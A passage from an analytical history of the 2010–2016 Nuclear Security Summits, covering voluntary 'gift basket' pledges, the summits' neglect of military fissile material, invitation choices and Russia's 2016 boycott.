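The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence* counts 14 further optional actions, though each signatory agreed to take at least one before the 2016 summit.

The IAEA had already published the guidance, and governments were free to ignore it. A government that signed the basket promised other leaders that it would put the guidance into practice at home. This would normally require writing the recommendations into laws and regulations that its reactor operators and laboratories must obey. An IAEA recommendation could then become a legal duty for a plant manager without a new treaty or any IAEA power to enforce it. Cann and colleagues report that the American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, called the result "the closest thing we have to international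 standards".

However, the legal force came only at the last step, which each government controlled. Signatories had to meet only the intent of the recommendations, and nobody was responsible for judging whether they had. In the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Certified Training*, a 2016 basket that built on the promise of competent staff, twelve countries said states would carry out the earlier pledge "at their own discretion". The recommendations were also vague in places, a complaint Bunn had made about an earlier version. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Security Implementation Initiative* reasonably concluded that the initiative would have a strong impact only if governments treated it as a foundation for further action.

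Progress was slow in the first year, and by March 2015 none of the 35 countries had reported to the IAEA on what it had done to carry out the pledge. Peer reviews were also infrequent when the pledge was made. The IAEA carried out three IPPAS missions in the year to June 2014, as many as in the year to mid-2009. Most of the later year came before the pledge, so the figure doesn't show whether the pledge worked, but the reviews would have to become much more frequent if 35 countries were to host them regularly. More encouragingly, the three missions went to Australia, South Korea and the United States, none of which fitted the old idea that these reviews were aid for countries with weak security.

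Of the eight nuclear-armed states at the summit in The Hague, Britain, France, Israel and the United States signed the basket, but China, India, Pakistan and Russia did not. According to *Nuclear Security Summit Joint Commitments* (Contreras, 2014), Russia signed only one basket that year, on the Global Initiative that it co-chaired with the United States. Pakistan also signed only one, on training centres, and China and India signed none.

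China and India changed course at the last summit, in 2016, when both joined the pledge on implementation and signed the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Countering Nuclear Smuggling* (2016). Davenport sees this as evidence that the summits had created momentum and built new norms. The timing fits, since the two governments had watched others make the pledge for two years and the Washington summit was their last chance to announce it among leaders. But the wording also left them a lot of freedom. Without knowing what either government later changed in its regulations, we can't tell whether its standards rose or it had found that signing required little of it.

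### Strong and weak baskets

The reviews of 2014 and 2015 both concluded that successful baskets promised a definite product or result, set aside time for the signatories to follow up, and reported to others. Weaker ones expressed concern about a subject without saying who would do what by when. Successful baskets also tended to have a government that took charge of meetings, drafts and reminders, as Britain and Jordan did. The table compares five other baskets, using findings from Cann and colleagues (2014, 2015).

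| Basket | Leader | Signatories | Promise | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport security (2012) | Japan | 5 | Hold meetings and bring proposals to the 2014 summit | Two meetings in 2013, with exercises at the second |
| Legislation kit (2012) | Indonesia | 18 | Support a kit to help countries write nuclear security laws | Kit finished by the 2014 summit; more than a dozen countries asked for a review of their laws |
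| Nuclear forensics (2014) | Netherlands | 24 | Support and improve four tools for tracing nuclear material | Online platform, lexicon, survey of methods and training course ready at the summit |
| Radiological security (2014) | United States | 23 | Secure the most dangerous radioactive sources by 2016 | All supported the IAEA's code of conduct by 2015, some perhaps before they signed |
| Nuclear terrorism (2012) | None named | 3 | No specific product | Attendance at workshops and conferences |

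Britain, France and the United States, the three signatories of the basket on nuclear terrorism, were among the most active countries in the series. They achieved little through this basket because they used it to restate their view of the threat.

The general finding calls for some caution. Progress is easier to see when a pledge has a clear target, and the 2015 review itself says that vague statements are hard to judge. Governments that badly want a result are also more likely to write a precise pledge, so their success may owe as much to their determination as to the pledge's precision. And the isotope basket missed its deadline despite having a small membership and a well-defined task.

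A deadline could also put countries off. In 2012 Germany led a basket on radioactive sources with 24 signatories and no common deadline. In 2014 the United States, which had not signed the German version, led a new one that committed its signatories to securing the most dangerous sources by 2016. Nine of the original signatories, including Finland, Poland and Switzerland, did not sign the new basket, while eight new countries joined. The reviewers do not know why the nine left, and suggest that such changes may just reflect how informal the process was. If the deadline was the reason, it was useful because it showed that these countries were less committed than the shorter 2012 commitment had made them look.

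The summits served as deadlines for all the baskets, as they did for house gifts. Cann and colleagues compare the summits with the 2015 Paris climate conference, where governments also made voluntary national pledges but agreed on a detailed system for monitoring and reporting them. The nuclear summits had no such system, so a basket without its own reports depended heavily on the next summit.

### Old work and reluctant states

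Some baskets repackaged work that governments were already doing. In 2012 the members of the Global Initiative and the Global Partnership each issued one describing how their existing activities supported the summit. Another listed five regional meetings that several countries had held before the Seoul summit for governments outside the summits. Including the statement on nuclear terrorism and one on a former Soviet test site, five of the 13 Seoul baskets were mainly about past work or existing positions. In 2014, 12 countries signed a basket celebrating that they had no HEU, although Denmark, Georgia, South Korea and Sweden had been free of it before the summits began.

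The cleanup of the Semipalatinsk test site, in what is now Kazakhstan, shows why work that began before the summits could still benefit from one. The Soviet Union carried out 340 underground nuclear tests there and left plutonium in the tunnels, where scavengers or terrorists could have recovered it. The United States began paying to seal the tunnels in the 1990s, but Russia did not fully disclose where the material was. Kazakh scientists told American colleagues about the remaining plutonium in 1995, and the three countries agreed in 1999 to investigate it.

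At the first summit in 2010, their presidents agreed to finish the job by the second. They announced in Seoul that the material was secure, although work at the site continued until October 2012. The basket only reported this result. The 2010 promise was more useful because it set an end date for a project that took more than a decade. Cann and colleagues credit the leaders' attention with getting it finished.

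After the Seoul summit, the Global Partnership set up a new group on nuclear and radiological security. It received over 100 project proposals in 2013, so the summit had helped to identify needs, but donors came forward much more slowly. By October, only about 15 percent of the proposals were under discussion and five were close to starting.

The more serious objection is that baskets let reluctant countries avoid commitments. The 2014 and 2015 reviews both warn that less motivated countries could "fall through the cracks", and the pattern of signatures supports this concern. Russia, which held more nuclear material than any other country, signed only baskets in 2012 that covered work in which it already had a leading role. Nuclear-armed China, India and Pakistan stayed out of nearly all baskets until 2016. Meanwhile, countries with no weapons-usable material, such as Georgia and South Korea,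 signed a great many.

These countries would not necessarily have promised more without the baskets. The likely alternative was a communiqué that Russia, China, India and Pakistan also had to approve, and they could have removed whatever they disliked. In that case, the 35 countries that signed the pledge on implementation would have had nothing comparable to sign. The baskets may still have weakened the communiqué, because a host that has a separate text for willing countries has less reason to fight over a sentence in the communiqué. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it would be hard to detect.

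### How a pledge by some countries can raise the standard for others

A group can help outsiders most easily by making something they want to use. The non-profit VERTIC wrote Indonesia's legislation kit, which contains a model law and is available to any country in six languages. The Dutch forensics institute published a lexicon of over 300 terms that anyone can install on a phone. By 2016, Japan's transport group had produced good-practice guides for air, rail, road and sea. A country could use any of these without joining a basket or agreeing with its sponsors.

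The legislation kit helps only where the obstacle is a shortage of expertise. An American lawyer told Arms Control Today that many of the countries still outside the CPPNM Amendment would get little from it. The United States, for example, already had nuclear security laws but still had not completed its ratification in April 2014.

Suppliers can also change what others do by changing what they sell. The American plan to stop exporting HEU for medical isotopes affected European producers whether or not their governments had signed anything. This works only if the group includes the main suppliers and customers have a substitute to switch to. The group working on reactor fuel included the main suppliers but did not yet have a substitute to offer.

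Outsiders have to be persuaded to join a pledge about conduct, such as Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation, and several features of this one made that easier. The sponsors used existing IAEA guidance, so China and India did not have to accept rules that a rival group had invented. Two thirds of the participants signed at once, including four with nuclear weapons, which made the absence of the others noticeable. The list of signatories was public, and governments that had not signed could still do so at the next summit. The sponsors also had the IAEA circulate the text in October 2014 so that any of its members could subscribe. Jordan was the first, in November 2015, and the pledge had 39 subscribers in December 2016 (Netherlands 2016). Most of the other baskets that the IAEA circulated attracted few countries from outside the summits.

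This kind of pressure also depends on early signatories losing little while they wait for the rest. In nuclear security they usually lose little, as Tobey argued about house gifts. But a bomb made from stolen material could go off anywhere, and thieves can look for the least protected site. Each new signatory that carries out its pledge leaves thieves fewer places to try, but doesn't reduce the danger from a badly guarded store in a country that never signed.

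## What the summits left out: binding rules and military materials

The gift baskets committed only the countries that signed them. The communiqués covered every participant, but governments accepted them partly because they created no new legal duties. The communiqués also barely dealt with the uranium and plutonium in military programmes, which made up most of the world's stock.

### Obligation in the communiqués

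In all four communiqués, the leaders affirmed the "fundamental responsibility of States" to keep nuclear material secure. In the 2010 communiqué, which the White House released, they added that this responsibility was "consistent with their respective international obligations", so governments took on no obligations beyond those in the agreements they had already joined. They also described the work ahead as "undertaken on a voluntary basis by States".

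For Seoul, the negotiators merged the communiqué and the work plan into one document. The Korea Economic Institute, in *2012 Seoul Summit* (2012), complained that this had weakened the language, with "we encourage" where the 2010 documents had "we will" or "we call on". The criticism is fair, but the Nuclear Security Summit's *Seoul Communiqué* (2012) also contained two new dates. The leaders wanted the CPPNM Amendment in force by 2014, though it did not take effect until 2016. They also encouraged "States in a position to do so" to announce "voluntary specific actions" to reduce the use of HEU by the end of 2013. Each government could decide whether it was in a position to do so and which actions to announce.

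In *The Hague Nuclear Security Summit Communiqué* (2014), published by the Council of the European Union, the leaders accepted a responsibility to keep material secure "at all times", but the measures they listed for showing that their security was effective were ones that states "may consider taking". In the final communiqué, which the Obama administration published as *Joint Statement—Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016), they resolved to carry out five Action Plans for what they would promote in the UN, the IAEA and three other bodies, but these plans were also voluntary.

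### Why governments refused binding standards

A useful standard has to specify the kind of attack a site must withstand, such as how many attackers there are, what weapons they carry and whether an employee is helping them. The leaders who met in 2010 agreed that nuclear terrorism was a serious threat. But in *Planning for Success at the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit*, a 2013 paper for the Stanley Foundation, Tobey writes that they could not agree on an assessment of that threat or on a minimum level of protection. Without that agreement, they had no specific standard to make binding.

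Binding rules would also have required compliance checks, and governments did not want outsiders examining their guards. Some countries also worried that security measures would restrict their right to peaceful nuclear energy, so the leaders promised in every communiqué that they would not. Countries' differing legal status under the NPT was another difficulty. Reporting from Washington, the Indian journalist Siddharth Varadarajan noticed that the 2010 communiqué, unlike most documents from the NPT system, made no legal distinction between nuclear-weapon states and the rest (Varadarajan 2010). That suited India, Israel and Pakistan, the nuclear-armed participants outside the treaty. Negotiators of a binding text would have found it harder to avoid saying which rules applied to whose weapons sites.

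Treaties are also slow, and Obama wanted results within four years. Tobey suggests that the leaders could at least have promised to apply the CPPNM Amendment before it entered into force. This would have taken little time, but Bunn found the amendment's rules too vague.

No international agreement obliged countries to post armed guards at their nuclear facilities, and in 2016 some still did not require them. Belgium attended every summit and in 2014 joined the pledge on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation. Yet Tobey reports that the Belgian government moved to put armed guards at its nuclear facilities, some of which held HEU, only after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015.

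There is some evidence that voluntary measures worked for the countries that used them. By March 2014, the IAEA had organised 62 IPPAS missions in 40 countries. Bart Dal, a former Dutch official who had served on such missions, said that every country had followed up on the recommendations (Arms Control Association's *States Commit to Nuclear Rules at Summit* (2014)). But a government that invites reviewers has usually decided to listen to them, so we can infer little from his observation about countries that never invited any. Kenneth Brill, a former American ambassador to the IAEA, told the same reporter that he welcomed the voluntary reviews but also wanted legally binding rules, with help for countries that could not meet them.

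### The dispute over reporting

Governments would not accept common rules, and an attempt to have them report through a common template also failed. According to *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation* (Cann 2012), the template was a matrix in which every country would have reported how it was carrying out the summit's commitments. The sherpas discussed it in Buenos Aires in November 2010 and dropped it after some participants put up "stiff resistance".

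Afterward, 48 of the 53 countries submitted free-form reports, according to a 2012 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by a coalition of non-governmental experts. Amandeep Singh Gill, who was India's sherpa and later wrote a history of the summits, calls this a "soft voluntary" reporting mechanism in *The 2012 Nuclear Security Summit at Seoul* (2020).

Governments rejected a reporting matrix, in which anyone could have seen a country's empty cells and compared them with a neighbour's, but nearly all filed free-form reports. As Cann points out, a country can use such a report to write about its strengths and leave out the areas where it is behind. Leaders also wanted achievements to announce at the summit, and a report was a good place to list them. The 90 percent therefore shows that governments were willing to publicise what they had done, but not that they were willing to let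 others judge it.

This made the summits' main goal hard to assess. Cann could check most house gifts from public sources because they described concrete actions, but the work plan's many caveats made it hard to track. She warned that without a common format, governments would struggle to show in 2014 that they had secured all vulnerable material. The Global Partnership had already faced this problem. In 2002 the G8 countries promised to spend $20 billion over ten years, but they published so little about it that their own experts could later assess only a selection of cases. Researchers at King's College had to rely heavily on interviews.

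In The Hague, the leaders noted "with satisfaction" that participants had fulfilled most of their earlier commitments. That may well have been true of the house gifts, but the leaders had no common record showing that it was true of the commitments in the joint documents.

In 2016, 17 countries produced a reporting template that combined in one document the information countries already had to provide under the CPPNM and Resolution 1540. Each country could adapt it. Britain and the United States were the only nuclear-armed countries to sign the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Consolidated Reporting*. The 2016 summit was the last, so leaders would not have to present the reports at a later one.

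### How much material was military

Tobey puts the world's stock in 2016 at about 1,366 tonnes of HEU and 507 tonnes of plutonium, and the military share at 83 percent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) gives the same share, slightly below the 85 percent the organisation had used two years earlier. The military share includes production stocks, material that governments have declared surplus, and fuel for warships, as well as warheads. The United States had set aside around 150 of its 600 tons of military HEU for its navy.

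For HEU alone, the military share was even higher. The Intercept's *Obama's Nuclear Security Summit Neglects 98 Percent of the World's Bomb-Ready Uranium* (2016) cites a US Department of Energy estimate that only 2 to 3 percent, or roughly 30 to 40 tonnes, was in civilian hands. If the figures are compatible, nearly all of the rest of the civilian stock, some 280 tonnes, was plutonium. Civilian HEU, whose removal the summits became known for, therefore made up about 2 percent of the world's weapons-usable material.

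Weight is a poor measure of danger, however. Thirty tonnes of HEU is enough for more than a thousand bombs at 25 kilograms per bomb, and much of it was at research sites that were easier to rob than a weapons depot. Military material can also be reclassified as civilian, as the uranium at Pelindaba was when South Africa ended the weapons programme it came from.

The summits' limited action on civilian plutonium is harder to excuse, since military secrecy did not prevent leaders from discussing it. In 2010 and 2012 they spoke of securing and consolidating plutonium. They did not encourage states to keep their stocks "to the minimum level" until 2014, and then only as far as national requirements allowed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative regretted that they never went further.

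### Why the summits kept to civilian material

Governments with weapons programmes regard them as central to national security, and their own laws often forbid officials to discuss how the programmes are protected. Tobey sums up the attitude of some as "secrecy is security". The existing rules did not cover military stocks, so they could not help overcome this secrecy. Governments had also excluded these stocks from the Global Initiative, and Jonathan Herbach, a legal researcher at Utrecht University, told Arms Control Today that the CPPNM has no mechanism for extending it to them.

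In a fact sheet quoted by The Intercept, the organisers of the 2014 summit said that weapons material was not excluded "as such", but that discussing it "could be an obstacle to achieving results" on civilian material. In the communiqués after 2010, the leaders kept that year's brief mention of weapons material but added nothing about how to protect it.

Before the 2016 summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed a small voluntary step, a gift basket for countries with military material. The countries would have repeated that protecting the material was important, and each would have described what it was doing. Several countries, which the organisation does not name, refused to sign.

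The other reason was disarmament. A discussion of how well countries guard their nuclear weapons would probably have led to the question of why they still have them, which many governments wanted to raise. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Non-aligned countries thought the nuclear powers had done too little. Holgate complains in her 2026 article for *The Foreign Service Journal* that some of these countries see nuclear security as a favour to the West, or believe that disarmament would remove the danger of nuclear terrorism.

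The Americans tried to keep nuclear security separate from disarmament. They put a lot of diplomatic effort into explaining how the 2010 summit differed from that year's NPT review conference, according to *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, an article by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on interviews with diplomats. Several countries still pushed for stronger language on disarmament in the Seoul communiqué, which delayed agreement on it until the last days before the summit.

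They gained very little in the communiqués. In 2012 the leaders reaffirmed the "shared goals" of 2010, which included disarmament, and in 2014 and 2016 they reaffirmed their "commitment" to those goals. They never used a communiqué to ask any country to give up a warhead. Countries that wanted more had to write their own statement, as a group did in 2014 under the title *In larger security*. Sixteen countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa, issued a sequel, the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on In Larger Security* (2016).

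### Break-ins at military sites

Leaving out military stocks mattered more because they were not always well guarded. On July 28, 2012, four months after the Seoul summit, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun named Megan Rice, broke into the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which holds the main American store of weapons-grade uranium. According to Tobey's paper for the Stanley Foundation, they cut through four fences and set off alarms. They then spent about 20 minutes at the outer wall of the storage building, hammering on it, spraying slogans and pouring human blood over it, before anyone stopped them.

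The guards had become so used to false alarms that nobody went promptly to look. One officer inside the building heard the hammering at half past four in the morning and assumed it was maintenance workers. The first officer to arrive stayed in his car, talking to his supervisor on the phone, and later failed to protect his gun from the intruders. Security for the uranium and the site cost about $150 million that year, so a lack of money explains the failure at most in part, although the contractors did complain about their funding. Norman Augustine, one of three outside experts who reviewed the failure for the energy secretary, blamed a culture of "tolerating the intolerable". He saw little reason why a well-armed group could not have followed the activists in.

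The activists did not get into the building, and thieves would still have had to break in and carry the uranium out. But the site had served as a model for others, and it was in the country that had started the summits. We know about these failures because American officials investigated them and published much of what they found. A similar lapse in a more secretive country might never come out, so known incidents are a poor guide to which military sites are the worst guarded.

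In 2010, unarmed protesters also entered a Belgian air base where the United States reportedly keeps nuclear bombs. Holgate considers the theft of a complete weapon extremely difficult, so the incident is stronger evidence of weak perimeter security than of a risk that a bomb could be stolen.

Fences also do not stop theft by employees. The Intercept quotes a leaked cable in which Anne Patterson, then the American ambassador to Pakistan, worried less about militants stealing a whole weapon than about someone in a government facility gradually smuggling out enough material to make one. The cable describes no actual theft. But in 1994 German police seized nearly 400 grams of plutonium and uranium oxide at Munich airport, and investigators believed it came from a military source. Even if it had all been plutonium, it would have been about a twentieth of the amount needed for a bomb.

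### Was the narrow scope a mistake?

Critics with different aims agreed that the summits had avoided the largest part of the problem, military material. Bruce Blair, a co-founder of the disarmament campaign Global Zero, said that leaders had almost entirely ignored material outside civilian use. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association called poorly secured military stocks "the elephant in the room". In its *National Statement* to the 2016 summit, Brazil objected that most of the world's fissile material was in military facilities without any international oversight or exchange of information.

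One contribution to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What path for nuclear security beyond the 2016 summit?* argued, more practically, that countries willing to give up their civilian material had already done so, leaving little more to gain unless governments turned to military stocks. This is too strong, because dozens of civilian reactors still ran on HEU in 2016, but it identifies a real limit on what another summit with the same agenda could have achieved.

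Defenders reply that the narrow scope is why the summits achieved anything. Tobey thinks the organisers "chose wisely" in leaving out disarmament and non-proliferation, which would have distracted leaders from a subject on which their interests were compatible. Sethi (2020), in *Learning Lessons From the Nuclear Security Summit Process*, a review of Gill's history, writes that this restriction "ensured the success" of the process. Tobey is a former American official and Sethi works at a research centre in New Delhi, and neither the United States nor India wanted a summit about its own arsenal. Still, the negotiations over the 2012 communiqué support their view. A few words about disarmament held up agreement until the last days, so a paragraph on inspecting weapons depots would probably have prevented it.

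Tobey adds that the exclusion was never complete. Resolution 1540 covers military stocks, and some officials who guard them helped write the IAEA's civilian guidance or attended meetings of the Global Initiative. They plausibly applied good ideas from this work at military sites, though he gives no example of a site that improved as a result.

The defenders' argument works better for the communiqués than for the gift baskets, which did not need everyone's consent. Britain and the United States could have signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's statement without Russia or Pakistan. They might have worried about annoying the others, but that is a weaker reason for holding back than the risk of losing a whole communiqué. Some new subjects could also be added without endangering the summits. American officials had resisted adding nuclear safety and radioactive sources to the Seoul agenda, but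 South Korea added them and the process survived.

The critics have shown that there was a large gap and that military guards can fail badly, but not that a summit could have closed the gap. The countries with the largest military stocks attended in 2010, 2012 and 2014 to discuss something else, and some might not have come if the invitation had mentioned their weapons.

### Voluntary openness and assurances

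Some governments individually said a little about their military stocks. In 2016 the United States and Britain described steps they were taking to protect their military material, and the United States published new figures on its HEU. Pakistan said it had secured material and "all related facilities" in "all places", which the Nuclear Threat Initiative reads as possibly including military ones. France announced an IPPAS mission and new reports under the CPPNM Amendment and Resolution 1540, but none of the French steps the organisation lists specifically concerned military material. The United States also said it would study whether its submarines could run on LEU, which could eventually remove the need for a large military stock of HEU.

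These statements are better than silence, but outsiders cannot check them. They also came mostly from the countries that were already the most open.

A more systematic proposal was for countries to give each other "assurances", meaning statements and actions that would show their security was good without revealing how to defeat it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative developed the idea in meetings with officials and experts that began in July 2012. The idea reached the sherpas in Istanbul that November, and their deputies discussed it again in The Hague in April 2013 (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2013). The initiative's suggestions included publishing the outlines of security regulations, hosting peer reviews, exchanging good practice, certifying staff, cooperating bilaterally and regularly declaring how much material a country held.

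The Hague communiqué took its list of voluntary measures from this work, although the leaders did not use the word "assurances". The list included published regulations, reviews, good practice and certification. It left out declarations of quantities, which would have been the easiest to compare and the most awkward for countries with secret stocks. In 2016 the leaders said only that such steps built confidence "where we choose to take" them.

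Tobey supported assurances but accepted that they could not guarantee good security at any particular site. They were useful because a manager who expects visitors has a reason to keep the alarms working. For military sites, he proposed that the nuclear powers, or the countries with the most material, jointly promise to protect all their weapons, HEU and plutonium against every plausible threat their intelligence services identified. The Bulletin contributor suggested a smaller first step, in which armed forces would share good practice that was not secret. The 2016 summit ended without a new joint commitment on military material or a decision about where governments should discuss it next.

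## Who was invited, who was left out, and Russia's boycott of 2016

Eight of the nine nuclear-armed countries came to the first three summits, although the leaders said little about military stocks. According to a CSIS article based on interviews, American officials first wanted about 20 countries to attend because they thought a small meeting of the most important states would have a better discussion.

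### From 20 countries to 53

The list of countries more than doubled before the first summit and was still growing in the last weeks. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Summit Set to Host World Leaders* gives the number the administration had confirmed earlier as 43, and the number on March 29, 2010, as 45. On April 6, White House Press Secretary Robert Gibbs read out the names of 47 countries, including the United States (White House, *Briefing by White House Press Secretary Robert Gibbs, 4/6/10*, 2010).

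South Korea added six more countries for 2012: Azerbaijan, Denmark, Gabon, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania. Loukianova writes that South Korea also invited INTERPOL, which had set up a team for nuclear and radiological emergencies the year before. The same 53 countries came to The Hague in 2014, and all of them except Russia attended the 2016 summit in Washington.

The White House was vague about how it had chosen the first 47 countries. A reporter asked Gibbs what the criteria were and which leaders were coming, and he answered only the second question. Five days later, in the White House's *Press Briefing on the President's Bilateral Meetings*, another reporter asked why Azerbaijan had not been invited. Holgate replied that there was "no magic to the process". She said the organisers could not invite every country with some nuclear connection, and had looked for a representative group from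 different regions, with and without nuclear weapons, and with large and small nuclear programmes.

Davenport later inferred a longer list of factors from the countries that attended. Most countries with weapons-usable material in civilian programmes took part, as did many with nuclear power plants and some that had supported earlier work on nuclear security. All the main regional and political blocs had members there. Other countries were relevant because of nuclear smuggling. Georgia's president, for example, told the 2010 summit that his security forces had seized weapons-grade uranium in a sting operation.

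With so many possible reasons for inviting a country, it was hard to justify turning one away. Bulgaria wanted to attend in 2010 but could not. It had a nuclear power plant, and BASIC (2016), a London think tank, lists it among the countries where research reactors stopped using HEU during the summit years. Holgate's criteria don't explain why Bulgaria was less suitable than New Zealand or Singapore, which had neither nuclear power nor weapons-usable material.

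Several other countries with HEU were missing. Davenport lists 14 countries that got rid of their last HEU between 2010 and 2017, and five of them (Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan) never attended a summit. Their absence did little practical harm to HEU removal, since they got rid of theirs anyway. But if invitations were meant for countries that held HEU, these five had a better claim to attend than some of the participants.

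The White House had clearer reasons for leaving out Iran, North Korea and Syria. Diehl and Humphrey report that it excluded them because they were not complying with their international obligations. BASIC reads the policy as a sign that "spoilers were not welcome". South Korea's president, Lee Myung-bak, was willing to make an exception for North Korea in 2012. He said its leader could come to Seoul if the country first made substantial pledges on nuclear disarmament, but it did not make them.

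### Iran's conference in Tehran

A week before the first summit, Iranian officials said that its outcome would not bind countries that had not been invited. That was true, but the communiqué did not bind the participants either. Iran also announced its own conference for April 17 and 18, four days after the leaders left Washington, under the slogan "Nuclear Energy for All, Nuclear Weapons for No One".

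Iran invited about 60 countries, and by two days before the opening, 35 had said they would send delegations. Iraq, Lebanon and Syria sent their foreign ministers. China, India, Pakistan and Turkey, which had all just been in Washington, sent lower-ranking officials.

The Iranian foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, said the Washington summit had discussed protecting nuclear material, while the Tehran conference would stress disarmament. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad wanted the IAEA to suspend countries that possessed nuclear weapons or had used or threatened to use them, above all the United States. He also proposed a new independent group to oversee disarmament. Several ministers demanded that Israel join the NPT. However, a Russian deputy foreign minister at the conference asked Iran to do more to ease concerns about its own nuclear programme.

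The conference gave Iran some publicity while the United States was seeking new UN sanctions against it. It also drew on a complaint, shared by many governments, that the nuclear powers wanted to discuss every country's duties but not their own duty to disarm. It hardly competed with the summit on nuclear security, since it had little to do with protecting uranium from theft.

The speeches in Tehran suggest that if Iran had been in Washington, it might have held up the communiqué over Israel's weapons, since the text needed everyone's consent. Even without Iran there, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, cancelled his trip to the 2010 summit and sent a deputy, allegedly to avoid questions about Israel's arsenal and its refusal to join the NPT. Britain had to weigh a similar risk in 2023, when it decided to invite China to the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park.

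### Was fifty the wrong number?

The organisers wanted a group small enough for serious discussion and large enough for other countries to accept as legitimate. CSIS concludes that a group of about fifty was too large for discussion and too small for legitimacy. Some governments complained that the group was too large for the serious discussion the Americans wanted, while others pointed out that developing countries resented being excluded in such numbers. The growing list also undermined the official excuse for leaving countries out, because it was hard to tell Bulgaria that the meeting had to stay small when 47 countries were coming.

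CSIS argues that inviting more countries would have done little harm. Fifty leaders were already too many for an intimate conversation. The summits helped mainly because each leader's attendance put pressure on officials at home, and this would have worked in additional countries too. The most substantial promises were in the gift baskets, which were voluntary, so another participant could not have weakened them.

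Holgate and Davenport defend the selection. Holgate writes in her 2026 article that Obama wanted a group "small enough and with enough at stake" for a meaningful discussion, and that the participants held more than 98 percent of the world's weapons-usable material. Meeting outside the existing institutions also let her team avoid some of the usual difficulties of UN negotiations.

The 98 percent figure is a weaker argument for inviting fifty countries than it seems. By Loukianova's count, only 25 countries still had such material in 2015, so more than half of the countries at the last summit had none. The Americans' original list of about 20 could have covered nearly all of the material. The others were there for reasons such as regional balance, which would also have justified inviting more countries.

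Davenport's case is stronger because it rests on how people negotiate. Each additional government would have made it harder to agree on a communiqué. A select group could also keep to one subject, whereas the IAEA gave nuclear security a lower priority than safeguards and technical cooperation. An invitation to a select meeting attracted even reluctant governments, and leaders who accepted did not want to be seen as failing to contribute.

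The six countries that joined in 2012 offer a small test of these claims. Governments made more pledges that year than in 2010, and Hungary, one of the six, gave up its last HEU in November 2013. Both might have happened anyway, but there is no sign that the larger group did worse. The long argument over the 2012 communiqué was about disarmament, which had already been difficult for the original 47.

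CSIS is therefore probably right about countries like Bulgaria. Inviting a dozen more of them would have made the meetings longer but removed some grievances. The argument doesn't work for an open invitation, which would have brought in governments that wanted a different summit and made attendance less prestigious. Davenport concedes that the exclusions did damage later, when outsiders were reluctant to adopt anything that came from the summits. A published rule for invitations, which CSIS in effect recommends when it asks for "clear justification", might have reduced this damage without inviting more countries.

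CSIS also recommends sharing leadership with countries that are not American allies. American diplomats offered Russia the chance to host the second summit, but Russia did not host it. Four years later, Russia cited American control of the process as one of its main reasons for leaving.

### Russia before the boycott

Russia had been one of the most useful participants. Since the 1990s it had worked with the United States to bring back the HEU the two countries had supplied to research reactors abroad. At the 2010 summit, President Dmitry Medvedev announced that Russia was closing its last plant for producing plutonium. This cooperation had survived disputes over missile defence and Georgia, as Hudson Institute's *Russia US Nuclear Cooperation Implodes* points out.

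Russia was less willing to discuss its own sites. Arms Control Association's *World Leaders Vow to Boost Nuclear Security* describes a memorandum from the 2010 summit in which Russia declared that all its nuclear material was reliably protected and that none of it was "vulnerable". By that account, Obama's goal of securing all vulnerable material required no further work in Russia.

In 2013 Russia insisted on a smaller replacement for the Nunn-Lugar programme. Kenneth Luongo, a former adviser at the US Department of Energy, said the decline in cooperation began then, before the crisis over Ukraine (Reif and Horner, 2014, *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting*).

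Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the same month as the summit in The Hague. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, still attended, and Russia and the United States both endorsed the communiqué. A diplomat who knew Moscow's position later said that Russia already had reservations at that meeting, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Plans Nuclear Summit Boycott*. The two countries continued some practical work after the summit, helping to remove highly enriched uranium from Poland and Kazakhstan in late September 2014.

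### The withdrawal

In mid-October 2014, Russia told the United States that it would not join the preparations for the 2016 summit. Later that month, it was the only one of the 53 countries to miss the sherpas' planning meeting in Washington. VOA's *Russia Tells US It Will Not Attend 2016 Nuclear Security Summit* (2014) reports that American officials at first disclosed only that Russia had missed the meeting, apparently to give Moscow time to change its mind.

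The wider decision soon leaked to the American press. On November 5 the Russian Foreign Ministry called the leaks an attempt to put pressure on it and published its reasons for the decision. The ministry said only that Russia would not take part in the preparations, which left room for Putin to attend the summit itself. But the Russian ambassador in Washington, Sergey Kislyak, told reporters the same day, "We are not planning to attend the summit."

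The ministry's first reason was that governments had carried out most of their promises, so the summits had almost exhausted their political agenda. This had some basis, since the leaders in The Hague had congratulated themselves on fulfilling most of their commitments. But many civilian reactors still used HEU, and the 2016 summit had the new task of passing the work on to permanent bodies.

The second reason was how the Americans planned to do this. They proposed that small working groups draft plans for the UN, the IAEA, INTERPOL, the Global Initiative and the Global Partnership. In the statement, which TASS carried at length, the ministry complained that the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands would have special rights as summit hosts, while most other participants would have no part in drafting the final documents. It called the plans "external interference" in organisations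 with more expertise and more democratic procedures. *Russia explains why it would snub nuclear summit* (Isachenkov, 2014) quotes the complaint that the United States wanted to be "the main and privileged player".

This objection had some merit. The plans for the five bodies were to be the summit's main result, and Russia had more influence in some of those bodies than it would have had in a working group. It co-chaired the Global Initiative and had a veto in the UN Security Council. Officials from several countries confirmed to Reif and Horner that other governments had also objected to the process.

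However, those governments stayed to argue. Holgate replied that the planning meetings existed largely to settle such objections. In late November a European official wrote that there were already new proposals for organising the work and that "nothing is set in stone". Russia could probably have won some changes if it had come to the meeting.

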